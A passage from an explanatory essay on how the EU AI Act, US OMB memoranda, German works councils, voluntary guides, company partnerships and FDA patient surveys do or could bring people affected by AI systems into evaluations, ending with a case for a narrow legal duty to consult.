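| A lender's credit model | Yes | The Act names credit scoring |
| A money-transfer service's fraud detector | No | The credit category excludes detecting financial fraud |

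Deployers do not have to carry out this assessment until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirement from 2 August 2026. It also lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, already requires for risky uses of personal data.

The GDPR requires an organisation making that privacy assessment to "seek the views of data subjects or their representatives", but only "where appropriate" (Ullstein et al.). The organisation may also protect commercial interests and security. An operator that interviewed applicants for its privacy assessment can therefore now use their answers in both documents, while one that judged interviews inappropriate can reuse the rest of its assessment without them.

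Article 27 requires the rail operator, which can contact applicants, to carry out the assessment. It doesn't require the operator to share what it learns with the supplier, which can change the tool. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an assessment the provider has carried out, even if the provider had no way to reach the people affected.

The EU's AI Office has to produce a questionnaire for deployers' fundamental rights impact assessments, and much may depend on what it asks. No questionnaire existed when *Proposing PaFRIA* set out a participatory version of the assessment. ENNHRI, a network of European human-rights institutions, calls stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments in its *Statement on ensuring effective Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025). If the questionnaire asked whom the deployer had consulted and what they objected to, the regulator could at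 least see when the answer was blank. Public authorities that want to start now can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which divides the work into five phases.

### Instructions to US federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how they may use AI. Its first detailed instructions, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set minimum practices for systems that affect people's rights or safety. OMB replaced these instructions in April 2025.

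| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that affect rights or safety | Those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety |
| Whose views agencies must seek | Affected communities and the public | End users and the public |
| Unequal performance between groups | Look for significant disparities, reduce them, and stop using the AI for decisions if the risk of discrimination remains | No separate practice, though an impact assessment must cover civil rights |

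Under the 2024 version, agencies had to consult affected communities "in the design, development, and use of the AI", according to Mondaq's *White House Finalizes AI Risk Management Standards for Federal Agencies*. If the feedback showed that a system did more harm than good, the agency was supposed to stop using it, as Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* explains. Consultation is still one of the seven minimum practices in the 2025 version, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

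The change from "affected communities" to "end users" matters most for people who are affected by a system but never operate it. The end user of a model that flags benefit claims is a caseworker. An agency could test the screens with caseworkers, put a comment form online for the public, and never meet a claimant whose payment the model had delayed. The 2024 memorandum also left a gap, because it accepted usability testing as one way to gather feedback.

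The 2025 version still has some force, because OMB gave agencies a year to document the practices and requires them to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its reasons. Small, short pilots are exempt, though people must be given a choice to opt out "when possible". A pilot can therefore affect many people before any duty to consult them applies. Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check, for example, used nearly 1,600 real welfare applications.

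The Federation of American Scientists describes the newer approach as more flexible and more dependent on each agency. The newer memorandum replaced the older one four months after the December 2024 deadline for agencies to comply, leaving little time to see how well the older one worked. Neither memorandum requires private companies to consult anyone about products they sell to the public. The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would require companies to consult relevant stakeholders, but Congress has not passed any of the versions introduced since 2019.

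### Germany's works councils

Germany has a stronger duty to consult, though only for employees. Under its Works Constitution Act, an employer planning to use AI in work processes must inform the works council, which employees elect, and discuss the plan early enough for the council's concerns to influence it. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats hiring an expert as necessary, and the employer pays. The employer also needs the council's consent for guidelines on selecting people for jobs, including guidelines drawn up with AI, and a conciliation committee can settle disputes over them.

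This arrangement provides most of what an evaluation team usually lacks. The council exists before anyone proposes an AI system, its members do the work during paid hours, and the employer can't just ignore their input. If the rail operator were a German company with a works council, experienced controllers on the council could question how the screening tool ranked recruits from ambulance dispatch. But rejected applicants don't elect the council, and its members already have the jobs the applicants wanted. Many workplaces also have no council.

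### What two voluntary guides ask of a team

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A speech-recognition company following it would first set a policy for gathering feedback from people outside the development team and deciding what to do with it. Next, with input from people of varied backgrounds and expertise, it would describe where people will use the recogniser and whom it could affect, and record who took part. It would then test the recogniser for bias and other risks, consult domain experts and affected communities about the tests, and give people a way to report problems. Finally, it would decide whether to launch and which risks to deal with first.

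The framework is voluntary, and it recommends that companies consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company that tolerates a lot of risk could therefore decide it doesn't need to consult anyone. The framework doesn't set a minimum standard for fairness or specify how many people to consult or what to pay them.

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, published in 2025 for companies new to public engagement, is more practical. It has five planning steps, each made up mostly of questions.

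| Step | What the speech-recognition team would work out | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives and risks | Why it wants accent speakers' help, and what they gain or risk | How much they should gain |
| Key actors | Which speakers or associations to invite | Who makes the selection |
| Capacity | Whether the budget covers fees, childcare, interpreters and follow-up | How much to pay |
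| Relationship | Whether speakers can withdraw their data or block the launch | Whether to give them a veto |
| Assessing the process | How speakers will check the findings and hear what happened | How much to publish |

Answering the questions can reveal obstacles before they stop a project. One question is whether people can take part without a confidentiality agreement, which a team would otherwise find out only when the legal department objected. But the company can end the engagement whenever it likes and keeps control of the information. A team could offer no fee, no veto and no publication, say so honestly in its answers, and still have followed the steps.

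*Practicing inclusivity in AI* (Park, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-day workshop for researchers and practitioners to try out the draft. The workshop could show whether the questions make sense to the people using them. Testing whether the guidance improves access would require comparing teams that use it with similar teams that don't, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for either guide.

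### Arrangements inside companies

Teams struggle to find people in the weeks before a launch, so a company could build relationships in advance, for example by paying a civil-society organisation a yearly fee to advise on evaluations across its products. No AI company appears to have published the terms of a lasting, paid partnership for fairness testing. The three disability organisations that built community scorers received funding for only three to four months.

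Airbnb has had a similar arrangement since 2020, when it began Project Lighthouse with the civil-rights group Color Of Change to measure racial gaps on its booking website. It reported that in 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. The project shows that a company can work with critics on a disaggregated evaluation and publish an unflattering result. It is less useful as a model for paying outside groups, because it isn't clear what, if anything, they receive.

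A regular fee could also discourage criticism, as other donations can. McCoy and colleagues found in 2017 that at least 83% of 104 large American patient-advocacy organisations took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. That doesn't prove the money changed what the organisations said. A fixed multi-year contract that the company couldn't cancel over an unwelcome finding would reduce the pressure.

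Companies could also share a panel. For example, the University of Illinois started the Speech Accessibility Project in 2022 with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The project pays people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy to record their speech, and recruits them with help from organisations that already know them. The university looks after the recordings. In an early test, training a speech recogniser on recordings from people with Parkinson's reduced its errors on similar speech by roughly 30%.

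Sharing participants greatly reduces recruiting. If finding 100 accent speakers takes 50,000 approaches, five companies working separately would need 250,000. But the Illinois project mainly collects speech, so its participants help companies test and improve speech recognisers without deciding which errors count. A shared panel could also discuss which errors count, if someone other than the companies set part of its agenda.

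A central team can keep relationships going when individual product teams break up. Google has worked with the Equitable AI Research Roundtable, a group of outside specialists in fields such as law, education and community engagement. Pfohl and colleagues consulted it when they designed their rubric for medical answers, so they didn't have to assemble a new panel. Its members are mostly experts, however, and if a central team knows only experts, every product team it helps will have the same limitation.

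No company seems to have published a rule that reserves money for community engagement before each launch. The amounts needn't be large. Paying fifty people £25 an hour for two hours and an association a £5,000 fee would cost £7,500, before staff time. With the money already set aside, the team could run a pilot without first proving that its product treats anyone unfairly.

Some companies tie launches to fairness results, at least on paper. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022, requires teams to identify groups that might get worse service, set performance targets for them, and test against those targets before release. One reason for the standard was the finding by Koenecke and colleagues that commercial speech recognisers made far more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft acknowledged that its own testing had not covered enough of the variety in people's speech and brought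 in a sociolinguist.

The effect of a launch condition depends on who writes it. An updated speech recogniser that gets 2% of words wrong for most speakers and 12% for speakers with a particular accent would pass a rule that allows a gap of ten percentage points, but fail a rule that no group's error rate may exceed 10%. Microsoft's standard leaves such targets to its own teams. If speakers with that accent helped to set the limit, the team would have to consult them before launch.

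### Patients and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults patients about medical devices through its Patient Engagement Advisory Committee, whose members are patients, carers and representatives of patient groups. The committee met in October 2020 to discuss AI in these devices. The FDA also encourages manufacturers to involve patients in designing clinical studies and accepts evidence about which risks patients would take for which benefits, though it requires neither.

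In 2015 the FDA approved a weight-loss implant that had missed its target in a trial, partly because a survey showed that some patients would accept its risks for the weight loss it produced. Patients with a working implant lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, and the target was 10. The survey, which the FDA sponsored, asked 540 people with obesity to choose between hypothetical weight-loss devices with different risks and benefits. Their choices showed how much weight loss would make a given risk acceptable.

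This is close to asking people with a particular accent whether a 12% error rate is good enough. The FDA used the answers of 540 people as evidence about an acceptable trade-off and remained responsible for the decision. Manufacturers have good reason to collect such evidence because they can't sell a device like this without approval.

The comparison has limits. A patient can refuse an implant, whereas a job applicant can't refuse a ranking without giving up the chance of the job. The survey's results also supported approval, so they don't show how a company would react if patients demanded a stricter standard. And patients use the device themselves, so this system has had little need to find people affected by a device they don't use. A regulator could pay for a similar survey of rejected applicants and publish the results for every supplier of AI screening tools.

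### Should the law compel consultation?

In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri see privacy law and AI law turning towards participation by the people affected. The best argument for making participation compulsory is that voluntary consultation reaches few of the people who are affected by a system but don't use it. Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends two months talking to applicants may lose a contract to one that doesn't. A rule requiring both companies to consult would remove that disadvantage.

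Companies can also benefit from not knowing about harms. Partnership on AI points out that engagement may reveal harms a company then has to address, when it might otherwise have released the product with "plausible deniability". A duty to engage would make it harder for the company to defend not knowing.

But a company can comply without learning much. Regulation seems more likely to make companies consult lawyers than affected people. Amsterdam did consult benefit recipients, but carried on against their advice. A badly designed duty could produce thousands of forms that show only that someone attended a meeting. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the EU assessment for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

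The other risk is to the organisations that companies would turn to. The European AI & Society Fund's *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (2024) describes civil society's resources for work on the Act as scarce and urges organisations to coordinate. Suppose that 2,000 deployers in one country each had to consult three organisations a year, and only 60 organisations knew enough about AI to help. Each would receive

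2,000 × 3 ÷ 60 = 100 requests a year.

Answering 100 requests at two days each would take 200 working days, which is nearly a full-time job. A small charity would have to refuse most of them, answer them carelessly, or neglect the people it exists to help. If the deployers had to pay for those days, the charity could hire somebody to answer the requests.

Sharing consultations would help more than money alone. If the 2,000 deployments fell into 100 types, such as tools for ranking job applicants, and each type needed one joint consultation, every organisation would get five requests a year instead of 100. Each deployer would still have to check how its own use differed, because a joint consultation about ranking tools might reveal that applicants want to know why they were rejected, but it couldn't reveal that this rail operator's tool ranks ambulance dispatchers too low.

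On balance, a narrow duty seems worthwhile for systems that decide things people can't easily refuse, such as jobs, credit and benefits. Deployers would have to consult people subject to the decision, or organisations close to them, pay for their time, and publish the main objections with a response to each. CECU similarly wants assessments to include stakeholders' input and to document the discussions and decisions. Publication would put benefit recipients' objections to a model in the official record, where councillors, journalists and courts could find them, though it wouldn't force a city to abandon the model.
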